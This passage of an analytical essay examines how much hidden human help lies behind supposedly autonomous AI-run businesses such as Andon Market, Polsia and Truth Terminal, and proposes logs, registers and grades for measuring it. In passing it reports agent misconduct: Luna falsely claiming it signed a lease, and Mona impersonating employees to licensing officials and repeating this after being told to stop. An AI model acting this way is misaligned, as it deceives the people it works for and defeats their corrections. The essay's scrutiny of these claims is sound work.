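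But the gap doesn't measure how much work people did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the features as two settings a developer can switch on. With an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, these settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A developer can switch them on quickly, but designing them presumably took OpenAI's engineers much longer.

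Whether the settings add help or remove a handicap is also debatable. OpenAI points out that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, which the official harness discarded after every action. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is reasonable. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that treats every company's models alike. The gap is the same size on either view, but the two sides disagree about which score represents the model without help. Testing a shop's agent by deleting its notes would raise the same objection, because few people would count an agent's memory of its own work as human input.

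The settings also contain no advice about the games. Any business that rents the model can use them, so they don't help to distinguish one business from another, and neither does the labour behind the model's training data. The procedure that made Claudius research prices before quoting them is different, because people wrote it for that shop after seeing the agent fail. An experiment on a shop's scaffolding should therefore keep general features constant and vary the parts that people wrote for the business.

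Agents sometimes write their own scaffolding. In a third harness, Astra could run code and wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it built a navigation program, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. If a shop's agent did the same, testers would need a version history to separate the agent's work from the owner's.

Comparisons between models can mislead if the harness also changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the comparison attributed part of the harness's effect to the new model. Project Vend has a similar problem because Anthropic changed the model and the scaffolding together.

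### A feasible test for an AI-run shop

Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs appears to have published an experiment that varies how much help a shop's agent gets. When Andon Labs replayed the dismissal at Andon Market, it compared seven models, but its published account doesn't describe a version without the staff's messages. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) comes closer for supply chains, because it prompts agents to act at each of Feng and colleagues' five levels. But these prompts change how much help the agent seeks, which is different from changing how much it gets.

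A shop is harder to test than a website because nobody can repeat the same week with a different amount of help. Customers remember the last giveaway, and the owner loses money if the unaided agent fails. It would also be wrong to withhold some help, such as a warning that the agent is about to break the law.

Replaying past decisions avoids most of these problems. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) notes that nobody has published a replay study of agents that analyse satellite images in emergencies, or a study in "shadow mode", where an agent works on live cases without its output taking effect. For a shop, a tester could pick 200 past situations at random, including some in which nobody intervened, and give them all to the same model. Half of the runs would use the shop's original prompt and tools, and half would use the current ones. Within each half, staff could step in on some runs but not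 others. Judges who didn't know how each run was set up would then decide whether its outcome was acceptable. The table shows invented results.

| Scaffolding | Acceptable without staff | Acceptable with staff | Staff contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 85% | 35 points |
| Current | 80% | 90% | 10 points |

In this example, the staff's contribution falls from 35 points to 10, even though every run uses the same model. People have moved much of their help into the prompt and tools, which raise the unaided result by 30 points. Repeating the test with a newer model would show how much of that help it still needs.

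The tester could also check the approval gates. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers some incorrect proposals to see whether they notice, and blocking those proposals before they take effect. A shop could add ten absurd orders to the queue. If the reviewer approved them all, the gate would be contributing very little.

Only a live trial can show how one decision affects the next, because recorded customers in a replay don't react and a bad order on Monday can't empty the account by Friday. Andon Labs' August 2025 report covered seven office vending machines. A company with that many could leave about half of them without help for a month, then swap the groups. Staff would keep stocking every machine but wouldn't edit any prompts. At the unaided machines, they would record when they wanted to step in, but do so only to prevent harm or a loss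 above a set limit. Each intervention would count as a failure of the unaided agent.

At the other machines, staff would log their help as usual. Their logs could include what *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) calls the handback rate, the share of interventions after which the agent resumes work. If staff took over refunds and never handed them back, they might log only one intervention even though they were now doing the whole job. Seven machines would be too few to detect a small effect, but they could reveal one as large as those in the web experiments.

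## How publicity shapes the evidence

Most of the people who supply the evidence on AI-run businesses have something to gain from a good story. An owner who left half of their machines without human help for a month might find that the agent can't manage alone. That result would make a weaker story than a shop that runs itself, though researchers would learn a lot from it.

### Who gains from which story

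Andon Labs benefits when people believe that its agents work alone. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, carries the slogan "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls safety from human oversight "a mirage". The company can also benefit when its agents fail, because it researches how to keep agents under control. Each blunder by Luna or Mona suggests that this research matters. The company has the least to gain from publicising an employee who quietly fixed a problem, since that makes the agent look neither independent nor dangerous.

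Companies that develop models benefit from results that make the models look capable or likeable. The profitable months at Anthropic's office shop suggested that Claude could do useful work, and Claude's promise to deliver snacks in a blue blazer made it likeable. A list of refunds that staff processed by hand would not have helped with either, so Anthropic had little commercial reason to count its staff's interventions, though this doesn't show that it held anything back.

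News outlets attract readers with simple claims, such as Good Morning America's headline that an agent runs the San Francisco shop "completely". The article reports that Andon Labs' own staff did the shop's human jobs until Luna, the agent, hired people. It also reports the founders' claim that they watched the hiring without intervening, which is narrower than the headline because hiring is only one function of the business.

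People who sell AI-run businesses, or advice on setting one up, use the claim of autonomy as advertising. In *Run your business without being in the room*, jonaxel uses Mona's order of 6,000 napkins to promote a £49 guide to running a business with agents. Operation Talon, a venture with several agents, made its first sale with a $29 guide to starting an AI automation agency.

### Polsia

Polsia sells companies without staff on a much larger scale. For $50 a month and 20% of revenue, its agents build and run a business for the customer, according to Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K*. Fanatical Futurist (2026) reports that Polsia raised $30 million at a valuation of $250 million, and that its founder claims to have no full-time employees. Some outlets call him Ben Broca and others Ben Cera. Warner's *Polsia*, an interview with the founder, introduces the business as a "zero-human company",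 a label that leaves out the founder himself.

Polsia used its own fundraising as a demonstration. In a launch post, Broca wrote that the agent had suggested raising money, so he gave it his inbox for 14 days. He wrote that the agent was now answering investors and negotiating terms, "all without me". But Broca had chosen to raise money and hand over the inbox, and a person would have had to sign any deal.

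The agent also supplied some of the publicity. henrythe9th states that the profile *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI* draws on the agent, a 15-minute call with Broca and an earlier interview that the agent shared. The profile describes the agent as running more than 5,900 companies "without Ben lifting a finger". Luna's false claim to have signed a lease shows why an agent is a poor source for such a statement.

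Zero ARR's *$30M for AISLOP* (2026), an anonymous and hostile audit, examined Polsia's public data and code on 22 May 2026. It found software for human reviewers to grade the agents' work and for measuring how closely the reviewers agreed. If that reading of the code is right, several people were probably checking the agents, though they could have been contractors. But grading finished work doesn't change the agent's decision, so the software is weak evidence that people were steering customers' companies. The audit also found that administrators could override any company, but this doesn't show how often they did.

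Polsia's customers may do more of the work than its reviewers do. The audit quotes a user who complained of wrong names in outgoing emails and said that "the user becomes QA", meaning the person who finds the faults. CzechCrunch's *Nová éra podnikání*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Polsia has 10,000 paying customers. If each spent one hour a week correcting an agent, they would do the work of 250 full-time employees while Polsia had no one on its payroll.

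The publicity around Polsia's revenue is selective on both sides. Polsia advertised a run rate approaching $10 million a year. According to the audit, Polsia got this figure by multiplying the last 30 days' payments by 12. The audit attributes only 48% of those payments to subscriptions and another 20% to money that customers had paid for advertising. The founder acknowledged in The Next New Thing's *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate* that some of the revenue does not recur and that about half of customers leave in their first month.

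Zero ARR then assumes that 48% of customers leave every month, so that 0.04% would remain after a year, and concludes that the recurring revenue is about zero. That doesn't follow, because customers who stay beyond the first month may leave much more slowly, and the calculation ignores new customers. In any case, neither side's revenue figure measures how much people helped the agents.

### Running Unattended

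Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a much smaller venture, in which an agent named Tally has $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. A person opened the accounts, provided a prepaid card and "stepped back". Tally sells a $39 guide to the system it runs on, with templates and weekly notes on the experiment.

This makes success hard to interpret, because each sale would count towards the target but might show only that people enjoy reading about AI-run businesses, not that the system works. By the end of the second day, Tally had attracted 24 visitors and sold nothing. It had also found another AI selling similar kits, whose site still reported no revenue after about 200 days.

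Tally is candid about some of this in its log. It reports that its emergency stop, a file named STOP, works in the cloud only because the agent chooses to obey it, and that it had corrected an overstatement about this in the guide. However, the second day's entries give revenue, spending and visitors, but not whether the owner sent any messages. The owner may have sent none, or the log may not cover them.

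### Truth Terminal

In 2024, the press celebrated a bot called Truth Terminal as the first AI millionaire. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, had trained it on his conversations with Claude and given it an account on X. It posted jokes and musings about a mock religion based on an obscene internet image. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October, someone else created a cryptocurrency token inspired by the bot's posts, GOAT, which the bot endorsed.

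Truth Terminal wrote the posts, but Andy Ayrey approved them before they appeared, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* (2024). Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes the bot's autonomy to post as "limited". The phrase "I select branches" in that interview, apparently from Ayrey, suggests that he chose among possible continuations of the bot's text. Ayrey also told Pirate Wires that there was "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet".

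Ayrey's defence, as quoted in The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, was that the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that he did not put messages into its prompts. He could still have chosen which drafts to publish, and that choice can matter a great deal. Suppose that one in 20 of a bot's drafts is funny. If it publishes drafts at random, 5% of its posts will be funny. If a person who writes nothing picks the funniest of every 20 drafts, about 64% of the posts will be funny.

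Ayrey disclosed that he also held 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000. He said he controlled the bot's wallet as well, so the "AI millionaire" was a wallet under a person's control. Blockworks estimated that the two wallets together held about 0.3% of all GOAT, all of it gifts. That share would be worth about $1.2 million at the total value of $413 million reported by The Defiant. Ayrey said he had not traded any GOAT and would not sell until he had published his plans for the project. When Andreessen's bitcoin arrived months earlier, the Daily Dot could not tell whether the bot had any access to it. The bot had also asked Andreessen for a stipend for its creator.

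The price of the GOAT token depended partly on people believing that the bot was autonomous. On 20 October, the bot misspelled "groups". Some followers concluded that a person was writing the posts, and the token fell by nearly 60%. Holders therefore stood to lose money if the public came to see the bot as less independent.

A typo was poor evidence of human input because, as Ayrey pointed out, language models can copy misspellings from the text they read. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024) preserves better evidence from the same day, a volunteer's note for X's fact-checking system that described the posts as "curated and posted by its human creator".

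### Medvi's two employees

Medvi, a telehealth company that sells weight-loss drugs, became a famous example of a business with almost no staff when the New York Times profiled it in April 2026. Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* (2026) reports that it had $401 million in sales in 2025 and two employees, the brothers Matthew and Elliot Gallagher, which works out to about $200 million per employee.

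Most of the people who do Medvi's work are employed by other companies. Medvi handles the website, checkout and customer service, with help from AI tools. According to Telecare Aware, OpenLoop Health and CareValidate provide the doctors, prescriptions, pharmacies, shipping and regulatory compliance. OpenLoop lists more than ten executives on its website, so its management alone is several times the size of Medvi's payroll. News Anyway's *MEDVi's Billion-Dollar Lie* (2026) also mentions "a few contract workers" at Medvi itself, but doesn't say how many or what they did.

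News Anyway reports that Medvi has more than 500,000 patients. If clinicians who aren't on its payroll spent only five minutes on each patient, that would take about 42,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work for one person.

Matthew Gallagher acknowledges that Medvi outsources this work, so it isn't exactly hidden. But the two-person story depends on a count of employees, which leaves the outsourced work out. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* is right that the story doesn't stand up to careful scrutiny. Medvi is also a weak example of an autonomous business because a human founder ran it.

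Futurism's *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* (2026) describes more serious problems, including invented patients in Medvi's advertising and a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration. Medvi blamed an affiliate's website for the letter. These allegations are relevant to whether customers could trust the company, but they don't help show how much of its work people did.

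### Four distortions

Quiet failures rarely enter the record. Patrick, in *My AI Agent CEO Has $9 in Revenue and Zero Excuses*, reported one subscriber after two days, and that was an internal test. AgentForge, in *The Python Scripts Keeping My AI Business Alive*, also had one subscriber, who the agent suspected was its own operator. Few people would hear about it if either venture closed. One reason, according to Tally, is that an agent that has stopped running can't report it. Zero ARR reported that only 7,437 (6.3%) of the 118,683 companies that agents had created on Polsia were active.

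If 1,000 people launch similar agents and 1% make money by luck, ten will have a success story. Readers who see only those ten will think the agents are much more capable than they are. Publicity may also skew estimates of human input, because an owner who keeps rescuing an agent or paying its bills is more likely to have a business that survives. The ventures that become well known may therefore have had more help than the ones that disappeared.

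Publicity favours amusing episodes over ordinary work, such as a reviewer approving a sensible order. When someone catches an agent's mistake, there is usually no funny event to report. If an employee had cancelled Mona's napkins, jonaxel could not have used them as an advertisement. Published episodes therefore overrepresent mistakes that nobody stopped, which makes agents look more independent and less competent than they are.

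Headlines that omit the owners' caveats are a problem even in small ventures. *My AI Agent Runs 24/7 Without Me* is an owner's account of a week with an agent that wrote and published articles. The owner reports reviewing the drafts before publication and making minor edits, which took about 15 minutes. That is a modest amount of work, but it makes the owner an approver, while the title implies they had no role. Because the owner disclosed the review, the title will mislead only people who read no further.

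**Customers drawn by publicity** make an agent's sales hard to interpret. Luna conceded in a post that some of Andon Market's customers came out of curiosity about the AI, and predicted that this would not sustain a three-year lease. The store's website, Andon Market (2026), appeals to that curiosity. It lists news organisations that have covered the store, including the New York Times and NBC News, and sells prints by "your AI store owner". It also quotes Luna as claiming credit for every product, every hire and every decision about how the store looks.

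The sales therefore depend partly on the work of the journalists who covered the store and the founders who gave them interviews. A similar shop without the coverage would probably sell less, however good its agent was. Luna argued that novelty brings people in once and that quality has to bring them back. The share of customers who return would be a reasonable test of this.

Publicity mattered even more for Truth Terminal. Helm reports in The Information that the bot had only a few dozen followers when Andreessen found it, and that someone created the token as his posts were drawing attention to the bot. The blog amistrongeryet pointed out at the time that people had sent the bot tokens for free, and that it had not created the token or earned its money by trading. The blog lists hidden human help and success through novelty among the common faults in startling stories about AI.

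### The case that owners have been candid

Anthropic and Andon Labs have published a good deal that makes their agents look bad. Andon Labs' founders told Good Morning America that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and brought in only $2,000. Petersson said the aim was to measure failures, not to show that AI should run every store. Anthropic's admission that its agents needed a lot of human support is credible because it makes their performance less impressive.

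Critics have incentives too. Zero ARR ends its attack on Polsia's "slop" with an appeal to readers to check its figures, but it also promotes a social media account at the top of the page. The false story about Builder.ai's 700 engineers shows that claims that exaggerate the human role can spread as easily as claims that exaggerate the machine's.

However, an owner could be candid about losses but not about human help, publishing every embarrassing order while leaving out the staff messages that prevented worse ones. Anthropic's acknowledgement of human support is therefore more relevant than its disclosure of losses.

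Funny failures can also lead readers to underestimate agents. If an agent places 1,000 orders and three are absurd, the coverage will be about those three. The best-known blunders at Anthropic's shop came from a 2025 model that newer models have surpassed, and many of the shop's customers were trying to trick the model. Someone who knows only these stories may wrongly assume that people did all the competent work.

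### Remedies

**Goals fixed in advance** would stop owners from choosing a measure after seeing the results. Running Unattended announced its budget, deadline and revenue target at the start. Polsia's growth claims show why this helps. According to Zero ARR, the founder said in April that the run rate had grown from $700,000 to $7 million in seven weeks, and in May that it had grown from $250,000 to $9.5 million in three months. Zero ARR treats these accounts as conflicting, but both could be true because the second period began about two weeks earlier. However, a founder who picks the starting point afterwards can pick the most flattering one.

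A revenue target doesn't measure human input. To measure it, an owner would have to announce which functions they would grade and over what period, who could intervene, and what would count as an intervention.

Complete logs would reduce selective reporting. For Truth Terminal, the drafts Ayrey rejected would show how much his choices shaped the account. For a shop, the log would need to include staff messages, prompt edits and refused orders. Someone other than the owner should keep a copy so that nobody can remove an awkward entry unnoticed.

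Publishing everything could harm customers and employees. Zero ARR found that public data for 16 of Polsia's companies exposed the owners' names and finances, even though the public dashboard setting was off. An owner could avoid this by publishing only the counts and letting an auditor read the full log.

Software can also limit what the owner can do in secret. Nous Research, an AI research group, points out that a developer can usually control an agent's memory, accounts, model and the code that connects them, and compares this to a "puppet show". It built a bot that posted every 30 minutes from an account that the developer had handed over to the software. Such a design could prevent a person from secretly writing or approving posts, but the original instructions would still influence the bot. The design also suits a social media bot much better than a shop, where people need to be able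 to stop an illegal or harmful order.

Outside observers could check whether a log is complete. They would need to see the staff's private discussions as well as the shop floor, and the observers' pay should not depend on what they find. Zero ARR did useful work without Polsia's cooperation, but it could only guess what the human reviewers did, whereas an observer inside the company could have asked them. Staff may hold back from helping the agent while someone is counting, as Starsky's safety driver did, so observers should also record mistakes that staff noticed and let through.

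**A register of all attempts** is the only one of these remedies that deals with unreported failures. Owners would list each venture before launch, with its start date, planned end date and chosen measures. If nobody reported a result by the end date, the register would show that it was missing. Medical researchers register clinical trials for a similar reason.

A voluntary register would miss people staging publicity stunts, who are the most likely to exaggerate. Readers could give unregistered ventures less weight, but headline writers probably wouldn't. It would be easier to start with companies that launch many ventures. Polsia already counts how many companies its agents have created and how many are active, and could add how often customers had to step in. Andon Labs could list every vending machine, store and café it has opened, including any since closed, with the hours its staff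 spent on each.

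## Grading the documented ventures

A complete log would correct much of the selective publicity about AI-run businesses, but few people would read all of it, so a one-page monthly summary would be easier to use. The record in the table below is this reference's own proposal, and no venture has adopted it. The example column uses the invented shop from earlier.

| Entry | What the owner reports | Example for one month |
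|---|---|---|
| Human hours | Time people spent, by kind of work | 80 on stacking shelves, 0.5 on approvals, 10 on rescues, 6 on prompts and tools |
| Approval gates | Decisions that waited for a person, the money they covered, and how many the person refused or changed | 10 of 200 decisions, $9,000 of $10,000, none refused |
| Interventions | Times people stepped in, split by whether the agent had asked | 4 requested, 11 unrequested |
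| Changes to the agent | The date, content and reason for each edit to its prompts, tools or model | 3 edits, including "9 May: must compare two suppliers, because it overpaid for crisps" |
| Longest period without intervention | Its length and the number of decisions the agent made in it | 5 days, 31 decisions |
| Checker | Who checked the record, who paid them and what they could read | An accountant paid by the owner, who read one week of staff messages |

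The owner would fix the list of business functions and the definition of "consequential decision" before the month began, and would publish an autonomy profile on the same page.

Requested and unrequested interventions need separate counts, since agents often don't ask for the help they need. The owner should also log corrections that didn't work. Andon Café would have at least one. PYMNTS reports that after Mona wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing officials in an employee's name, someone told it to stop, and it did it again in another colleague's name.

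The longest period without intervention would mean little without a count of the decisions the agents made during it. One message that Anthropic published from Claudius and Seymour Cash's overnight chats about "eternal transcendence" gives a duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes. If that figure is right, people left the agents alone for a long time, but this is poor evidence that they could get through a working day without help.

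### Certificates and interaction cards

The closest precedent is the autonomy certificate, which Feng and colleagues proposed along with their five levels. It is a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. An outside body, such as a government agency, a non-profit or a company, would issue it. The developer would give that body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent acts at a particular level and no higher. The body would then run its own private tests and grant the certificate if the agent behaved as the case described. Otherwise, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case.

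The developer would need to renew the certificate after changing the agent or its environment, although minor updates could go through a faster review. Anthropic would have struggled with this because it revised the shop's set-up throughout the second phase. The proposed record would only have required it to list each revision with its date.

Certificates also don't address the problem of exaggerated publicity. They set a maximum level of autonomy, which is useful for managing risk. A level 3 certificate, for example, would give people some assurance that an agent will consult its user before it acts. But publicity tends to overstate how autonomous agents are, so readers need evidence that people did not help. A level 5 certificate would rule nothing out, since 5 is the top of the scale, and the staff of a shop that held one could still be stepping in to help its agent every day.

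Mathematicians have also faced exaggerated claims. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed "human-AI interaction cards" for mathematics papers, after consulting mathematicians who wanted more openness about what the AI contributed. Each card lists, in order, what people asked or did and what the AI produced, and links to the raw prompts and outputs.

One of their cards covers a paper about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Two mathematicians asked for a proof of an inequality, and an AI model supplied a correct one. They then asked for a harder extension, and Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, returned an outline with the crucial ideas. The mathematicians worked out the details and found some simpler proofs themselves. The researchers classed this paper as a collaboration, the middle of three levels from "primarily human" to "essentially autonomous".

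For papers in the upper two levels, the researchers suggest that authors publish at least the prompts and outputs that contain the AI's essential new ideas. A similar rule for shops would require the owner to publish the messages that changed an important decision. At Andon Market, these would include the full text of what staff told Luna before it recommended dismissing an employee.

A written declaration is quicker to produce than a card. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) contains one, in which the author reports writing most of the paper, directing AI tools that made the tables and figures, and using AI to correct the grammar and help find references. The declaration includes no prompts, so readers have to trust the author.

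Interaction cards suit short exchanges, and the Google DeepMind researchers acknowledge that some collaborations would not fit their template. A shop's agent may exchange thousands of messages in a month, so the proposed record uses counts and hours instead.

A card can also leave out the work of selecting results. The researchers ran Aletheia on 700 problems that a public database listed as open. People graded 200 of its candidate solutions, and only 13 correctly answered the intended question. The researchers class these results as essentially autonomous because people corrected only minor inaccuracies in them. That fairly describes each solution, but people also had to find the 13 among the 200. A shop owner could have similar influence by letting an agent propose 20 products and stocking the best one. The record would therefore count the 19 rejected proposals as refusals.

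### Grades for four ventures

The table below grades each function of four ventures by the role that the owner's team played. Lassiter and Bent note that autonomy can also be graded by the agent's performance or role, and that most evaluations rely on capability tests. The team's role is more suitable here because the question is how much people contributed. The grades also follow Li and colleagues' standard for chemistry agents, which gives credit only for what an agent has demonstrably done without a required human step.

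The numbers are the five levels defined earlier: operator (1), collaborator (2), consultant (3), approver (4) and observer (5). "People only" means no account describes the agent as taking part. "Not published" means the accounts by owners and reporters don't provide enough evidence for a grade. That label is less certain for HurumoAI, because Ratliff told much of its story in a podcast and may have mentioned some of the missing details there.

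| Function | Project Vend, phase two | Andon Market | Andon Café | HurumoAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal set-up | Not published | People only | 2 | Not published |
| Choice of goods or product | 4 | 4 or 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Pricing | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | Not published |
| Payment | 4 | 4 or 5 | Not published | Not published |
| Disputes | 2 or 3 | 2 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Redesign of the agent | People only | 1 | 1 | People only |

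No function gets a plain 5, because that would require evidence that people did nothing but watch. Where the table gives "4 or 5", the accounts describe the agent making decisions and don't mention anyone helping, but they don't rule out help. Luna's post for Andon Market about orders that nobody approved beforehand comes closest to the evidence needed for a 5, but nobody outside the company has checked it.

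The ventures look most alike in pricing. Bloomberg reports that Luna decides what to charge, and Business Today credits Mona with setting the café's menu prices. Mona also seems to have negotiated unusual deals by itself. PYMNTS reports that a customer paid $952 for 300 codes for free coffee, or about $3.17 a cup, and that a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The grade for Project Vend is more debatable, because people wrote the procedure that Claudius followed when it quoted prices. In the table, that procedure counts as redesign of the agent. Someone who regards it as standing advice about prices could reasonably give pricing a 3.

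Project Vend gets a 4 for payment even though people made the payments, because Claudius chose what to buy and a person had to approve the purchases. It also gets a 4 for choice of goods, because anyone who could refuse a purchase could keep a product out of the shop.

Luna had a corporate credit card, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*, so it could presumably pay suppliers itself. Its payment grade covers purchases but not wages. The café is harder to grade because the accounts don't show who paid the invoices. Mona did place ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees, which suggests nobody was approving its orders one by one.

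The café's grade of 2 for legal set-up combines very different tasks. Andon Labs signed the lease. Mona then analysed it and drew up a list of urgent tasks, including registering the food business and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. According to Daily Sabah, Mona also arranged contracts for electricity and internet. Graded separately, the lease would be "people only" and the contracts perhaps 4 or 5.

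The café's other score of 2, for choice of goods, depends on whether the baristas count as part of the owner's team. Mona designed the menu, but at least one barista has said he can add his own items. PYMNTS reports that Andon Labs formally employs the café's workers, so they are counted in the table as part of the team. A grader who counted only the company's technical staff would give the menu a 4 or 5.

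HurumoAI gets a 2 for its product because Ratliff decided it should be built around AI agents, while the agents named it and wrote the code. A stricter grader could give it a 1, since the agents often did nothing until Ratliff prompted them.

Disputes produce the least certain grades, partly because each venture has published only a few. In Project Vend, the overseers once took control back from the agents, as a collaborator can. In other cases, colleagues only gave advice, as a consultant would, and it is unclear whether those colleagues should count as part of the owner's team or as customers. The grade for Andon Market is based on the dismissal. People did more than approve Luna's recommendation in that case, although Andon Labs' own description of it would merit a 4.

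The café and HurumoAI get higher grades for disputes because their agents dealt with them themselves, not because they handled them well. Willison quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order it had got wrong. At HurumoAI, agents phoned users who had reported bugs, and Megan dismissed the intern by voicemail while Ratliff watched. Neither venture has published enough about complaints from paying customers to grade those separately.

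In all four ventures, people kept control over redesigning the agent. Andon Market and the café get a 1 because Luna can request new capabilities and Mona's instructions told it to ask for tools it needed, though people decided whether to grant these requests. Control over redesign affects every other row, because whoever rewrites an agent's prompt can change how it prices, buys and argues.

The ventures could complete very little of the proposed record from what they have published. None has released its total human hours, a count of interventions or a complete dated list of edits, and none names an outside checker. Anthropic could partly complete the entry for approval gates for Project Vend, since a person checked every purchase in the second phase, but it hasn't published how much those purchases cost.

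### Three objections

Human managers don't work alone either. When a chain hires someone to run a shop, head office usually signs the lease, a bank limits the manager's spending, and a lawyer or a more experienced colleague answers difficult questions. So it may seem unfair to count this kind of help against an AI agent. Luna makes the same comparison when it calls the people who help it "the Board".

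This is a good reason not to treat a low grade as a failure. Andon Labs' signature on the lease, for example, doesn't show that Luna is a worse manager than a person would be. Measuring help doesn't require assuming that less is better, and a shop with a human manager could keep the same record for comparison. If head office spent ten hours a month correcting that manager's decisions, spending ten hours a month correcting an agent's would look normal.

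Such a comparison would probably also reveal help that human managers don't need. Ratliff had to delete false memories from his chief executive, and Andon Labs had to prompt Luna to look for a staff handbook that Luna had written. Responsibility differs too. Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked in Daily Sabah who would be to blame if a customer of the café got food poisoning. A human manager might have to answer for that personally, but an agent can't, so the café's owner has an extra reason to supervise an agent. At most, the objection supports the claim that an agent does a manager's job. Andon Labs also claims that its ventures have no human "decision-makers", which would be untrue if a board made decisions.

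The work of recording every intervention is a more practical concern. A café worker who has just stopped an agent from ordering more eggs has customers to serve, and a founder working alone may not want more paperwork.

If the invented shop's staff took a minute to record each of the 10 approvals and 15 rescues, they would spend 25 minutes a month on the log, about 4% of the 10.5 hours they spend on the approvals and rescues. Software could record much of this automatically, since approvals usually leave a trace and Mona's baristas already communicate with it on Slack. Keeping the log would also take less work than the assisted evaluations that Feng and colleagues propose, because it covers work the shop is already doing.

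Phone calls, in-person conversations and hours of work would take more effort to record. The owner could log these in full for one randomly chosen week each month, and log only major interventions, such as a dismissal or a cancelled contract, the rest of the time. The owner should label the resulting monthly totals as estimates. A very small venture could begin with its approval gates and dated edits, which take the least work to record. Even those records would have resolved some of the uncertainty about Project Vend.

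The most serious objection is that owners will game any grade they have to publish. Test drivers of self-driving vehicles sometimes avoided taking over when they knew someone was counting takeovers, and a shop's staff could similarly avoid stepping in.

The record makes this harder because it has several entries, and improving one often worsens another. Removing the approval gates would lower the number of approvals but would probably lead to more rescues. Putting the staff's advice in the prompt would reduce rescues but lengthen the list of edits. Staff could keep both rescues and edits low by letting bad orders through, but the shop would then lose money, and a checker might find staff messages discussing the mistakes. This protection would disappear if investors or journalists reduced the record to a single score, so the owner should never publish one.

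Human hours are the easiest entry to falsify, because an owner can leave some out without changing any other figure. Only a checker who can read staff messages and speak to staff in private is likely to notice. Without an independent checker, even a very detailed record is therefore only the owner's claim. It is still more useful than the claim "run entirely by AI", because it is specific enough to disprove. For example, if an owner reported no unrequested interventions in June, a single message from a former employee could prove them wrong.
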